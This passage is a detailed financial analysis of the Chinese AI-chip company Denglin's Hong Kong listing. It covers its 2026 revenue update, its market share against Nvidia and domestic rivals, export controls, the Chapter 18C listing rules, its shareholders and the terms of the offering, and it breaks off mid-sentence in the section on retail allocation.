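On 18 November, eight days after the listing, Denglin published a voluntary update, which the financial portal 中财网 reproduced as *自愿公告 - 最新业务发展情况* (2026). Revenue for the nine months to September was above RMB 500 million, about 592% more than a year earlier. The company had 123 customers in the period, of which the top three accounted for 50.7% of revenue and the top five for 68.8%. Denglin shipped more than 27,990 boards.

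Denglin warned that its auditor had not confirmed the figures and that they might change. It gave no profit, margin, licensing revenue or cash balance, so the update does not show whether hardware sales now cover their costs. The shares ended that day at about HK$193, according to 中金在线, still well below the offer price.

Sales for shorter periods can be calculated from the update and the prospectus together. Revenue for January to September 2026 was "above RMB 500 million", 592% higher than a year before, which implies about RMB 72 million for the same months of 2025. Subtraction gives the sales for the remaining periods. Because the 2026 figure is only a minimum, the results derived from it are approximate.

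| Period | Revenue (RMB million) | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Jan–Apr 2025 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| May–Sep 2025 | about 66 | 13 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | about 99 | 33 |
| Jan–Apr 2026 | 200.4 | 50 |
| May–Sep 2026 | about 300 | 60 |

Sales were still growing, but much more slowly than the 592% suggests. Average monthly sales rose by about half between late 2025 and early 2026, and then by a fifth. Denglin made more than half of its 2025 revenue in October to December, so growth in those months of 2026 will be measured from a higher base. If it keeps selling RMB 60 million a month, its revenue for that quarter will be about 82% higher than a year earlier.

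The number of boards per month grew 39%, while revenue grew 20%. Subtracting the 10,246 KS cards sold by April leaves about 17,700 boards for May to September, or 3,550 a month, compared with 2,560 a month before. If hardware again made up 83.2% of revenue, the average board sold for about RMB 14,100, roughly 13% less than in early 2026. The highest possible average is RMB 16,900, which assumes Denglin earned nothing from licensing or other services. A fall in price would fit the reports of competition, but a shift to smaller cards would also lower the average, and some boards may have been shipped before Denglin could count them as sales.

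This calculation treats the 27,990 boards as the nine-month total, following Denglin's announcement. 东方财富网's *登临科技-P前九个月收入超5亿元 同比增长592%* (2026) describes the figure as a running total up to 30 September, which is hard to reconcile with the accounts. Denglin had already sold 16,646 KS cards by April, so at most 11,344 boards would remain for the next five months, and each would have had to sell for far more than before to produce the reported revenue.

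On these numbers, hardware sales may have just about covered Denglin's costs after April. From January to April, costs other than the direct cost of sales were roughly RMB 20 million a month on the adjusted basis. Card sales of RMB 50 million a month at a 42% margin would yield a gross profit of about RMB 21 million. A small fall in the margin, or higher research spending, would turn that into a loss.

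The wider customer base is the best news in the update. The top five customers made up 68.8% of sales in the first nine months of 2026, well below the top five's 83.0% in 2025. Comparing the nine months with the first four exaggerates the improvement, because a longer period includes more buyers, but that can't explain the fall from the full-year 2025 figure. If the same five customers led from January to April and from May to September, their share in the later period was about 54%. The 118 other customers spent about RMB 156 million over the nine months, an average of RMB 1.3 million each.

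东方财富网's *登临科技-P前9个月收入同比增长592% 客户集中度大幅下降* (2026), a Securities Daily article, concludes that a few customers did not drive the growth and that Denglin has moved well beyond trials and small batches. The number of boards supports the claim about trials. The claim about customers goes too far, since three buyers still provided half of the revenue, about RMB 250 million. The customer count also doesn't show how many bought again, which would be the clearest sign of lasting demand.

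### Cash and short-term debts

At the end of April 2026, Denglin had RMB 449 million in cash and cash equivalents (deposits and similar holdings it can quickly turn into cash) and RMB 609 million in current liabilities (obligations due within a year). 金融界 says this gap of RMB 160 million puts some pressure on the company's cash, but does not break down the liabilities.

The makeup of Denglin's current liabilities matters because not all of them require a cash payment. Denglin must pay bank loans and suppliers' bills in cash, but if a customer has paid in advance, it can meet the obligation by delivering the cards. Investors in Chinese start-ups also often have a right to make the company buy back their shares if it fails to list. Accounting rules can require the company to record that right as a debt, although it normally lapses once the shares are trading. If much of the RMB 609 million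 was of this kind, the gap was less serious than it looks.

Besides cash, the assets available to pay short-term debts also include customers' unpaid bills and the inventory of finished cards. At early 2026 sales levels, payment terms of 30 to 90 days would mean that customers owed Denglin RMB 50 million to 150 million at any time, so unpaid bills and inventory together could have covered the gap.

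Rapid growth uses up cash even when each card makes a profit, because Denglin has to pay for manufacturing before it can deliver a card and may then wait three months for the customer's money. From May to September it shipped 3,550 boards a month, which would have cost about RMB 33 million a month to produce at the estimated early-2026 unit cost. If Denglin pays three months before delivery and collects three months after, about RMB 200 million is tied up at any time.

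## How large is Denglin in China's AI chip market?

Denglin was the third-largest supplier of GPGPUs for "enterprise AI" in China by 2025 revenue, according to its prospectus. The ranking comes from Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy that prepares market studies for many companies listing in Hong Kong. The table uses prospectus figures that 金融界 and 北京商报 reported. The amounts in the last three rows are estimates based on the market shares.

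| Supplier | 2025 revenue in this market (RMB million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9,800 | 83.1% |
| AMD | 1,400 | 12.3% |
| Denglin | 116 | 1.0% |
| Unnamed Chinese company | about 106 | 0.9% |
| Unnamed Chinese company | about 94 | 0.8% |
| All others | about 220 | 1.9% |

Nvidia sold about 85 times as much as Denglin, and AMD 12 times as much. Denglin led the fourth-placed company by only RMB 4 million to RMB 16 million, allowing for rounding, so one medium-sized order could have reversed their positions.

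Denglin ranks third overall, behind two American companies, which makes it the largest Chinese supplier in this market. RFID世界网 calls it "third" among domestic firms, confusing the overall ranking with the domestic one. A China Business Journal article on 东方财富网 gives Nvidia's revenue as RMB 980 million, a tenth of the correct figure. At Nvidia's 83% share, that would imply a total market of about RMB 1.2 billion, but the same article gives the total as RMB 11.8 billion.

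### What counts as enterprise AI?

Denglin's RMB 116 million is its entire GPGPU product revenue for 2025. Frost & Sullivan therefore counted every card Denglin sold as enterprise AI, including those that analyse pictures from street cameras.

The market totals also suggest that "enterprise AI" is defined broadly. Frost & Sullivan divides China's GPGPU market into only two parts, enterprise AI at RMB 11.8 billion and public cloud at RMB 111.8 billion, so enterprise AI seems to include everything outside the public cloud. That is a wider category than the private-cloud servers Denglin now concentrates on.

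Denglin ranked as high as it did partly because the category is broad. Its KS cards, the products behind its move into private cloud, brought in RMB 75 million in 2025, or 0.6% of the enterprise market. Most of Denglin's other sales in the category came from its older Goldwasser cards. Without those, it would have ranked below both of the unnamed Chinese companies, unless those companies also relied on sales outside private cloud.

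### Denglin's share of the wider market

Denglin's share shrinks quickly as the definition of the market widens.

| Market in China, 2025 | Size (RMB billion) | Denglin's share |
|---|---|---|
| GPGPUs for enterprise AI | 11.8 | 1.0% |
| All GPGPUs | 123.6 | 0.09% |
| All AI computing chips | 208.8 | 0.06% |

Nvidia had 81.9% of revenue in the overall GPGPU market, and AMD had 9.7%. The three largest Chinese suppliers earned RMB 3.1 billion, 1.6 billion and 1.5 billion. The prospectus places Denglin in the top ten with a share below 1%. Its share was in fact less than 0.1%.

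Denglin's share is larger by units than by revenue. It sold 12,144 boards in 2025, according to RFID世界网, and Frost & Sullivan estimates that suppliers shipped about 2 million GPGPUs in China. That gives Denglin roughly 0.6% of units, if each board counts as one chip. Denglin's small boards sold for about RMB 9,500 on average, compared with about RMB 62,000 for the average GPGPU. Most spending in the market goes on large, expensive boards.

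The widest market also includes RMB 85.2 billion of non-GPU chips, mostly specialised AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend series. A company equipping its own server room can buy these too, so a ranking of GPGPU suppliers leaves out some of Denglin's strongest domestic competitors. China Daily (2026) reports that Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba have each shipped several hundred thousand AI chips.

How large Denglin looks can depend heavily on the category chosen. The GPGPU ranking excludes the Shenzhen company Intellifusion (云天励飞) because its inference chips are built around neural processing units, which are circuits specialised for AI. Intellifusion's enterprise business earned RMB 536 million in 2025, more than double the year before, according to its *关于2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026), a reply to questions from the Shanghai stock exchange. That is 4.6 times Denglin's card sales, although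 the figure also includes computing services and licensing.

International Data Corporation (IDC), another research firm, counted more than 1.9 million AI chips shipped for servers in China in the first half of 2025, according to China Daily. At that rate, the full-year total would be more than 3.8 million, close to Frost & Sullivan's 4 million.

Estimates of Nvidia's share are harder to reconcile. Jon Peddie Research's *Enflame completes China’s four dragons IPOs* puts Nvidia at roughly 55% of China's AI accelerator shipments in 2025. Of 4 million chips, that would be 2.2 million, more than all the GPGPUs Frost & Sullivan counted. The two firms must be defining the market differently, so their percentages should not be combined.

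### Competitors' revenue

Most of the better-known Chinese GPU companies are several times Denglin's size. The table gives total revenue, including any from other products.

| Company | 2025 revenue (RMB million) | Multiple of Denglin's |
|---|---|---|
| Hygon | 14,377 | 84 |
| Moore Threads | 1,505 | 8.8 |
| Enflame | 990 | 5.8 |
| Denglin | 171.3 | 1 |

Hygon also makes server CPUs, so its total sales overstate its lead in GPGPUs. The prospectus does not name the Chinese suppliers in its ranking, but 北京商报 suggests that the largest, with RMB 3.1 billion of GPGPU revenue, is Hygon. If so, GPGPUs made up about a fifth of Hygon's sales. Hygon also made a profit of about RMB 2.5 billion in 2025, which it can use to pay for new chips.

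北京商报 says the supplier with RMB 1.5 billion is probably Moore Threads, whose total revenue matches. The supplier with RMB 1.6 billion may be MetaX. 杨 puts the 2025 revenues of MetaX, Biren, Moore Threads and Enflame each on the order of a billion yuan.

Iluvatar CoreX is closer to Denglin in size and target customers. Its revenue was RMB 539.5 million in 2024 and RMB 324.3 million in the first half of 2025, according to the press release for its share offering. By the end of June 2025, it had delivered more than 52,000 GPGPUs to over 290 customers in fields such as finance and health care. It also had a product line designed for inference. Denglin sold about 32,000 boards from the start of 2023 to April 2026.

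The figure for Enflame comes from Global Times' *China's GPU unicorn Enflame Technology gains STAR Market IPO approval* (2026). According to an article on Futu, a brokerage's news site, Enflame told the Shanghai exchange that its chips are domain-specific processors and not GPGPUs, although the press usually groups it with the GPU companies. Enflame's sales would therefore count towards the RMB 208.8 billion market but not the RMB 123.6 billion one.

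Denglin has been catching up with Enflame in 2026. Enflame expected its first-half revenue to more than triple, to between RMB 1.06 billion and 1.15 billion. Mint's *China's ‘fourth little AI dragon’ goes public*, which reports this forecast, gives the range as RMB 10.6 billion to 11.5 billion. That is ten times too high, since a third of even the lower amount would be more than three times Enflame's revenue for all of 2025. Denglin's revenue for the same six months was probably about RMB 320 million, if sales in May and June matched the average for May to September. On that estimate, Enflame's revenue was about 3.5 times Denglin's, down from 5.8 times in 2025.

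### Restrictions on Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's large share is under pressure from both governments. The United States requires a licence to export powerful AI chips to China. It introduced the rules in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Their main measure of performance is

peak speed in TOPS × number of bits in each number.

Under the 2023 rules, any chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence, and lower limits applied to chips with a lot of computing power for their size. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market with an 8-bit speed of about 296 TOPS, which gives it a score of about 2,370. The fastest KS product would score 4,480.

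Nvidia deliberately slowed the H20 but kept its memory bandwidth at about 4,000 GB/s, nearly five times the KS maximum. The H20 would therefore generate text for a few users much faster than Denglin's fastest card.

In April 2025 the US government required licences for the H20 as well, and in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the government.

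Chinese authorities also pressed large technology companies to avoid the H20 in 2025, and by February 2026 they were restricting purchases of the H200, according to *國產GPU* (2026), an article from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet. Looser US export rules therefore did not automatically reopen the market. In its October 2026 prospectus, Denglin still described Nvidia's and AMD's high-end cloud products as subject to export limits and in short supply.

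Frost & Sullivan estimates that Nvidia's share of all AI computing chips in China fell from 48.5% in 2025 to 37.7% in the first half of 2026. The 2025 figure is consistent with Nvidia's 81.9% share of GPGPUs, because both correspond to sales of about RMB 101 billion. Nvidia's sales would have held steady despite its smaller share only if the whole market had grown to 29% above its average 2025 level.

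Denglin can have taken only a small part of the market share Nvidia lost. At the 2025 market size, those 10.8 percentage points are worth about RMB 11 billion in half a year. Denglin's estimated revenue for that period, including licensing, is RMB 320 million, less than 3% of that amount. Larger Chinese chipmakers probably took most of the rest. Dong Peng, an economist quoted in ECNS's *China's AI chip sector charges ahead* (2026), said the export limits had opened "a precious market window" for domestic firms.

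### The case for private cloud

According to 杨, most Chinese GPU companies concentrate on training and running models in the public cloud. Denglin chose a part of the market that these companies had not prioritized.

Some of the largest public-cloud customers are also hard for an independent chipmaker to win. Alibaba and Baidu have their own chip units, and Tencent owns 20% of Enflame and accounted for 84% of its 2025 sales, according to Mint. Private-server buyers are smaller and more numerous, and few could design a chip.

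*企業AI時代下算力架構重塑與硬體演進* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese technology research firm DIGITIMES, lists control over costs and data, response time and reliability as reasons for companies to run AI on their own equipment. DIGITIMES also expects demand for inference to grow faster than demand for training, which would suit Denglin's cards.

Denglin also has a supply advantage if it is right that restrictions affect enterprise products less than cloud chips. Its rapid growth in 2026 fits this claim.

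### The case against it

If restrictions matter less for smaller products, they also give Chinese suppliers of those products less protection from Nvidia. In 2025 suppliers other than Nvidia and AMD had 4.6% of the enterprise market and about 8.8% of the public-cloud market. The enterprise market was harder for domestic companies to enter than the public-cloud market, which Denglin had avoided.

Larger Chinese rivals could also enter this market easily. Iluvatar already sells inference cards to businesses, and Intellifusion and Huawei offer other kinds of chip. A company that has developed a large cloud chip can reuse much of its design and software in a smaller card. The falling margin on KS cards suggests that competition has already begun to affect Denglin.

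Customers can also use cloud services instead of owning servers. DIGITIMES notes that cloud providers are investing heavily and expanding their AI services to keep business customers. Private servers often cost more per answer because they gain less from batching and may stand idle at night.

The largest limitation of Denglin's niche, enterprise AI, is its size. The public-cloud market was more than nine times as large in 2025, and Frost & Sullivan expects it to be 4.6 times as large in 2030. On that forecast, annual sales would grow by RMB 382 billion in public cloud over the five years, compared with RMB 97 billion in enterprise AI. Denglin intends to expand beyond its niche with the second phase of its next chip generation, which is planned for the second half of 2027 and aimed at public cloud and large computing centres.

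Software may matter more than the choice of niche in the long run. In an interview with etnet, an analyst at SinoPac Securities (Asia) said they expect the market to support many kinds of AI chip, because applications differ so much, but only one or two dominant software platforms. Denglin does not need to build a rival platform because its chips are compatible with CUDA, but this will not stop customers from switching to competitors that offer the same compatibility.

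### How credible is the growth forecast?

Frost & Sullivan expects the enterprise market to reach RMB 108.5 billion in 2030, growing 61.3% a year from 2026. Four years of growth at that rate multiply the market by 1.613⁴, or 6.77. The forecast for 2026 must therefore be

108.5 / 6.77 = RMB 16.0 billion,

which is 36% more than in 2025.

The prospectus compares market growth of 58.1% a year from 2021 to 2025 with forecast growth of 61.3% a year from 2026 to 2030. Starting the second period in 2026 makes the forecast look more favourable because it leaves out the slower growth between 2025 and 2026. Measured from 2025, the forecast is for 55.8% a year, slightly below the earlier rate but still enough for the market to grow more than ninefold in five years.

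The table shows the effect of slower growth after 2026. The 40.5% rate is Frost & Sullivan's forecast for public cloud. The 33% rate comes from its earlier forecast for total GPGPU shipments from 2025 to 2029, which Cheng reported in the article published with Iluvatar.

| Annual growth, 2026–2030 | Enterprise market in 2030 (RMB billion) | Value of a 1% share (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|
| 61.3% | 108.5 | 1,085 |
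| 40.5% | 62 | 620 |
| 33% | 50 | 500 |

The new forecast for the whole GPGPU market is broadly consistent with the earlier one. It implies that revenue will grow 37% a year from 2025 to 2030, which would match the earlier forecast of 33% annual growth in units if average prices rose about 3% a year. This agreement is weak evidence because both forecasts come from the same consultancy. Neither the earlier shipment forecast nor DIGITIMES's expectation of strong inference demand supports the specific figure of 61.3% for enterprise AI.

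Applicants for a Hong Kong listing commonly commission these market studies. Another applicant, an AI computing equipment company, disclosed in its draft prospectus a fee of RMB 600,000 to Frost & Sullivan. Denglin probably had a similar arrangement. A paid study can still be accurate, but the client has an interest in how the consultancy defines the market, and the definition used here puts Denglin third.

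The other applicant's study is based on the assumption that social, economic and political conditions will remain stable. If Denglin's is too, that is a weakness, because the market depends heavily on trade policy. Wider access to Nvidia's chips could increase total sales while reducing the share left for domestic companies.

At least one growth rate in the reported figures must also be wrong. 金融界 gives the global GPU market as RMB 1.69 trillion in 2025 and 6.17 trillion in 2030, with growth of 62.7% a year from 2026. At that rate, a market of 6.17 trillion in 2030 would be only 0.88 trillion in 2026, about half its 2025 size. The figures for China's market do not have this problem.

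Denglin's results so far in 2026 suggest it is growing much faster than its market. If cards again made up 83.2% of revenue, Denglin sold at least RMB 416 million of hardware in the first nine months. Three-quarters of the forecast 2026 market is RMB 12 billion, so Denglin's share would be about 3.5%, up from 1.0% in 2025.

To keep its 3.5% market share until 2030, Denglin would need annual card sales of about RMB 3.8 billion by then under Frost & Sullivan's forecast, or RMB 1.8 billion if the market grew by 33% a year after 2026. Its card sales from May to September were equivalent to about RMB 600 million a year.

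## How could a loss-making company list, and who owns it?

Most companies that join the Hong Kong exchange's Main Board must pass one of three financial tests, which BDO's *Gateway to Hong Kong Listings* (2026) describes. The profit test requires at least HK$35 million in the latest year and a combined HK$45 million in the two years before it. The other two tests require annual revenue of at least HK$500 million, and one of them also requires HK$100 million of operating cash flow over three years. Denglin lost RMB 281 million in 2025 on revenue of about HK$200 million, so it failed all three.

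Denglin listed under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules. Hong Kong introduced this chapter in March 2023 for "specialist technology companies", which may need years of research before they earn much.

### Which companies qualify?

To use Chapter 18C, a company has to fit the exchange's definition of specialist technology and pass its eligibility and suitability checks, according to a guidance letter from the exchange's operator, HKEX (2023). The definition covers five fields: information technology, advanced hardware and software, advanced materials, new energy and environmental protection, and new food and farming technologies. Biren's December 2025 prospectus classes the company's GPGPUs as semiconductors, a category within advanced hardware. Denglin also makes GPGPUs.

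Chapter 18C classes an applicant as commercial if it had revenue of at least HK$250 million from its specialist technology in its latest audited financial year, and as pre-commercial if it had less, as the law firm Howse Williams explains in its *Corporate News Alert*. Commissions for bringing buyers and sellers together do not count towards this revenue, according to Charltons' *New HKEX Listing Regime for Specialist Technology Companies Launches 31 March 2023*.

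Denglin's 2025 revenue was RMB 171.3 million, or between HK$185 million and HK$205 million depending on the exchange rate used. This was below the annual revenue threshold, so Denglin counted as pre-commercial even though it had been selling chips for years. Its revenue from January to April 2026 was about HK$237 million, close to the threshold, but only revenue from a full audited year counts.

Denglin could probably have avoided Chapter 18C by waiting. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was above RMB 500 million (about HK$590 million). Once its 2026 accounts were audited, it could have applied under the ordinary test that combines revenue with a market value of at least HK$4 billion.

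### The market-value test

The exchange has changed the minimum market value twice, once before and once after the rules took effect. Mondaq's *Hong Kong Stock Exchange finalises listing regime for specialist technology companies* gives the amounts in the first proposal and the final rules. KPMG's *Temporary modification of the requirements for Specialist Technology Companies and De-SPAC Transactions* (2024) gives the later reduction.

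| Type of company | Proposed in 2022 | Rule from March 2023 | Temporary rule from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | HK$8 billion | HK$6 billion | HK$4 billion |
| Pre-commercial | HK$15 billion | HK$10 billion | HK$8 billion |

In the table, HK$8 billion was the new pre-commercial minimum and HK$6 billion was the old commercial one. 金融界 mistakenly reports that the exchange cut the pre-commercial minimum from HK$8 billion to HK$6 billion.

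The exchange and Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) made the reduction in response to market feedback and changing conditions, according to HKEX's *Joint Announcement of the SFC and the Exchange* (2024). They set it to last three years from 1 September 2024. Simmons & Simmons' *SFC and HKEX Temporarily Modify Rules for STC and De-SPACs* gives the end date as 31 August 2027, which matches the three-year term, but KPMG gives it as 31 July 2027.

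Denglin was worth HK$14.1 billion at the offer price, according to 杨, so it passed even the original HK$10 billion test and did not need a lower threshold. The HK$15 billion minimum proposed in 2022 would have excluded it, because reaching that value required a price of about HK$246 a share.

The temporary reduction gave Denglin more room when it applied to list. Investors had valued the company at RMB 7.19 billion in January 2026, or about HK$8.5 billion at the November exchange rate of roughly RMB 0.84 to the Hong Kong dollar. Under the HK$10 billion rule, it would have needed a higher valuation to qualify.

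### Research, investors and working capital

The remaining tests check whether a company without much revenue has real technology, outside support and enough money. They are stricter for pre-commercial companies because these are riskier, according to Charltons' *HKEX publishes consultation conclusions on new listing regime for specialist technology companies*.

A pre-commercial company must normally devote at least half of its operating expenses to research. The minimum falls to 30% if its revenue was between HK$150 million and HK$250 million, as Denglin's was in 2025. The company must meet the minimum in at least two of the three years before listing and over the three years as a whole.

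Research made up an estimated 76% of Denglin's operating costs in 2023, 73% in 2024 and 65% in 2025. Those costs were RMB 342 million, RMB 338 million and RMB 365 million, calculated by adding gross profit to the net loss. They cover everything except the direct cost of sales, net of other income. The exchange defines operating expenses slightly differently, but research's share was so far above 30% that the difference could hardly matter.

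The investor test looks for "sophisticated independent investors", typically funds with at least HK$15 billion under management or large companies from the same industry. Founders and controlling shareholders don't count. The exchange applies two measures:

- **Early backing:** Between two and five such investors should normally have held at least 10% of the company between them for the 12 months before it applied. At least two should have held 3% or more each. Large cash investments can satisfy the test instead.
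- **Total backing at listing:** All such investors together should hold at least 25% of a pre-commercial company worth less than HK$15 billion. The figure is 20% for one worth between HK$15 billion and HK$30 billion.

Denglin applied on 27 February 2026, so money from the January round came too late to count as early backing. The most likely early backers are Northern Light Venture Capital and Oriza, a state-owned investment group from Suzhou. Together they hold about 20% after the listing. If so, other qualifying investors would have needed to hold about 5% more. If Denglin had priced its shares above HK$246, these two firms would nearly have met the requirement alone.

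A pre-commercial company also needs enough working capital to cover at least 125% of its expected costs over the next 12 months. Denglin's costs in January to April, including production but excluding share-based pay and similar items, averaged about RMB 45 million a month. At that rate, it would need about RMB 675 million. It had RMB 449 million in cash at the end of April, but the rule lets a company count the money it raises in the offering.

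### The "-P" mark

Denglin's stock name ends in "-P" to warn investors that the company listed as pre-commercial. While the mark remains, Denglin must report regularly on its research and its progress towards the revenue threshold. It also needs the exchange's consent for any deal that would fundamentally change its business. If the exchange decides that Denglin no longer has enough of an operating business, it can give the company up to 12 months to recover before cancelling the listing.

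To remove the mark, Denglin must show the exchange that it now meets the requirements for a commercial company. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was more than twice the HK$250 million threshold. Card sales alone would have exceeded the threshold if they made up the same share of revenue as in January to April.

But those figures are unaudited and do not cover a full year. Denglin's audited results for 2026 are due by the end of March 2027, and it could apply after publishing them. A successful application would show that the company had enough sales, but the revenue test does not require a profit.

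### When can founders and early investors sell?

Chapter 18C stops the people who run a pre-commercial company from selling their shares for 24 months after listing. Denglin's founders, executive directors, senior managers and leading researchers therefore cannot sell until 10 November 2028. The investors that met the early-backing test have to hold their shares for 12 months. For a commercial company, the two periods are 12 and 6 months.

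Chinese company law bars anyone who owned shares in a mainland company before its public offering from transferring them during the first year of trading. All of Denglin's earlier investors therefore have to wait until 10 November 2027, whether or not the exchange counted them as early backers. The law also limits directors and senior managers to selling a quarter of their shares each year.

The restrictions keep many shares off the market for now. Denglin has about 61 million shares, of which it sold 6.1 million in the offering. Investors outside the founders' group owned about 33 million before the offering, more than five times as many as Denglin sold, and will be free to sell them in November 2027.

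Removing the "-P" mark may allow the founders to sell sooner, because a commercial company's founders have to wait only 12 months. It would change little for the early investors, since the one-year rule in Chinese law would still apply.

### Other approvals

A mainland company needs the exchange's consent to list and must also file its plans with the China Securities Regulatory Commission, which can stop a foreign listing that breaks Chinese law or threatens national security. The commission published Denglin's filing notice on 6 November, a day after applications for the shares closed. The commission had probably completed the filing earlier, because the exchange usually expects the notice before a hearing.

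东方财富网 reported that the notice also allowed 45 shareholders to convert 54,583,999 unlisted shares into H shares, the class that trades in Hong Kong. The unlisted shares were about 99% of the shares that existed before the offering. Without this conversion, their owners could not have sold them on the Hong Kong exchange even after the restrictions ended.

In Hong Kong, the SFC can object to a listing and the Registrar of Companies registers the prospectus, but neither they nor the exchange vouches for the business. The standard notice at the front of Biren's prospectus, for example, states that the exchange, the SFC and the Registrar take no responsibility for its contents.

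### Funding before the listing

Denglin raised about RMB 1.5 billion from investors, according to 杨. It needed much of this money to cover its losses, which came to RMB 926 million from 2023 to April 2026 alone. Northern Light invested repeatedly. Oriza joined in the C round of financing in 2021 and later invested more through several funds.

Denglin's last private financing, in January 2026, valued the company at RMB 7.19 billion, including the new money. The round was called "D2+++" because Chinese start-ups add plus signs when they extend a financing stage rather than start a new one.

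If the number of shares stayed the same between January and the offering, the January investors paid about RMB 131 a share, or HK$155 at the November exchange rate. The offer price of HK$231 was 49% higher. At the 19 November price of HK$169.2, the January investors still had a paper gain of about 9%, while buyers in the offering had lost 27%.

Investors' right to sell their shares back if a company fails to list can account for much of the company's reported loss. This right accounted for RMB 674 million of Biren's RMB 1.54 billion loss in 2024. Such items had less effect on Denglin's losses. In 2025, it excluded a total of RMB 77 million from its adjusted loss, including share-based pay.

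### Who controls Denglin?

The founders and the vehicles that hold shares for staff have agreed to vote together. The table combines the stakes reported by 杨 with the company's value at the offer price. The last row includes most buyers in the offering.

| Shareholder | Stake after listing | Value at HK$231 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff vehicles | 36.22% | HK$5.1 billion |
| Northern Light Venture Capital | 10.14% | HK$1.4 billion |
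| Oriza group | nearly 10% | about HK$1.4 billion |
| All others | about 44% | about HK$6.2 billion |

The founders' group held about 40% before the offering. If it bought none of the new shares, its stake is now smaller but still gives it a great deal of power. Hong Kong's rules treat anyone with at least 30% of the votes as a controlling shareholder. Under Chinese law, mergers, changes to a company's constitution and changes to its share capital need two-thirds of the votes cast, so a group with more than a third of all votes can block them.

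Ordinary decisions, such as choosing directors, need only a majority of the votes cast. The founders' group would have that majority by itself if holders of less than 72% of the shares voted. If more voted, it would need support from other shareholders. Northern Light is a likely ally because it incubated the company and one of the founders, Li Jianwen, used to advise Northern Light.

Several other shareholders have links to the Chinese state. One is China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes military and civilian electronics. Through a subsidiary, it also controls Hikvision, whose investment fund holds a separate stake in Denglin. Another is the China Internet Investment Fund, which the finance ministry set up with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Qualcomm China is also a shareholder. Its parent, the American chip designer Qualcomm, sells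 its own AI inference cards. Each of these investors holds less than Northern Light, the largest outside shareholder.

### A customer, a supplier and a city as shareholders

Hikvision was both an investor and an important early customer. Having a customer as a shareholder can help a young chip company, because the customer has a reason to test unfamiliar products and explain what is wrong with them. But sales to a shareholder are weaker evidence of demand, because it may buy partly to support its investment.

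If Hikvision still buys Denglin's cards mainly for smart cities, its purchases can account for little of Denglin's recent growth. Smart-city sales brought in about RMB 20 million in January to April 2026, a tenth of total revenue. Even if Hikvision bought all of those cards, Denglin earned about RMB 180 million from other sales.

Tongfu Microelectronics packages and tests Denglin's chips, and one of its investment vehicles bought shares in Denglin as a cornerstone investor. The vehicle paid 200 million, according to 杨, for less than 2% of the company. This stake gives Tongfu some reason to reserve capacity for Denglin. But Tongfu would still gain from charging Denglin more, because it earns all the profit on its packaging work and owns only a small part of Denglin's profit. Denglin may also find it awkward to move the work to a cheaper competitor.

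Oriza's interests are different again, because it invests on behalf of the city of Suzhou. It has put in about RMB 650 million, including its purchase in the offering, and at the offer price its stake was worth nearly RMB 1.2 billion. Suzhou also gains jobs, taxes and a chip company for its industrial park. Oriza first invested three years before Denglin moved its headquarters from Shanghai to Suzhou. This fits a common arrangement in China, in which a city invests in a company that later moves there, but it doesn't prove that the two sides had one. A city can be a patient shareholder, though it may object if Denglin wants to move work somewhere cheaper.

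Under Hong Kong's rules on conflicts of interest, a shareholder with 10% or more of a company is a "connected person". The company must normally announce significant deals with such a holder, and the largest need a vote by the other shareholders. Northern Light holds just over 10%. Its stake would fall to about 9.99% if the banks had Denglin issue all the extra shares under the over-allotment option, but that is unlikely while the shares trade below the offer price.

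A prospectus must also disclose whether any director, or any shareholder with more than 5%, has an interest in the company's five largest customers or suppliers. Tongfu's stake is too small to trigger either rule by itself, and so is Hikvision's if it is below 5%. Routine purchases by these companies would then not need other shareholders' approval.

Two new customers provided 63.7% of revenue in January to April, and sales to them are the most important to check. Neither 杨 nor 金融界 names them. Their orders are good evidence that the KS cards can compete if both customers are independent of Denglin's shareholders. A link between either customer and a state-owned shareholder would make the growth a weaker guide to how Denglin would fare with other buyers.

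## What was sold in the offering, at what price and to whom?

Denglin sold 6,125,000 new H shares at HK$231 each, in lots of 25. The new shares made up 10.1% of the company after the offering. Existing shareholders sold nothing, so all the proceeds went to Denglin.

The table shows what the sale would have raised at other prices in the advertised range, converted at HK$7.84 to the US dollar, the rate given in CNA's *Chinese chipmakers Denglin, Xinde trade mixed in Hong Kong debuts*.

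| Price per share | Gross proceeds (HK$ million) | Gross proceeds (US$ million) | Value of the company (HK$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HK$231 (bottom of the range and final price) | 1,414.9 | 180 | 14.05 |
| HK$259.50 (midpoint) | 1,589.4 | 203 | 15.78 |
| HK$288 (top) | 1,764.0 | 225 | 17.52 |

东方财富网 reported that Denglin could raise at most HK$1.764 billion, which matches a top price of HK$288. Denglin priced the shares at the bottom of the range and so raised HK$349 million less.

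Denglin raised HK$1,312.4 million after listing costs of HK$102.5 million, or 7.2% of the gross proceeds, according to the company's allotment announcement, reproduced as 中财网's *[HK]登临科技-P:最终发售价及配发结果* (2026). Some reports give the net amount as HK$1.48 billion, an estimate that assumes the midpoint price, according to a 东方财富网 article from 1 November. 东方财富网's *新股定价丨登临科技今日上市，获逾2倍认购，每股定价231港元，一手中签率100%* (2026) wrongly gives it as the net amount at the final price, at which even the gross proceeds were smaller.

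### A smaller sale than planned

Press reports in March said Denglin aimed to raise US$300 million to US$400 million. The offering would have raised less than that even at the top price, so weak pricing explains only part of the shortfall. Denglin also offered fewer shares than it had permission to sell.

China's securities regulator had cleared Denglin to issue up to 11.04 million new shares. That is exactly 9.6 million plus 15%, the usual size of an over-allotment option, so Denglin may originally have planned to sell 9.6 million. At the prices it later advertised, 9.6 million shares would have raised US$283 million to US$353 million, close to the March target. If that was the plan, Denglin cut the number of shares by 36% before it opened the offer. But companies sometimes ask the regulator to clear more shares than they expect to sell.

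### Retail investors

Denglin received 3,809 valid applications for the 306,250 shares in the retail tranche. Applicants asked for about 646,000 shares in total, worth HK$149 million at the final price. Every applicant received at least one lot, but the larger applications were only partly filled. On average, applicants asked for about 170 shares and received 80.

The retail tranche was 5% of the offering, the normal starting point under Chapter 18C. The rules move shares from the international tranche to retail investors when retail demand is high, a step known as clawback:

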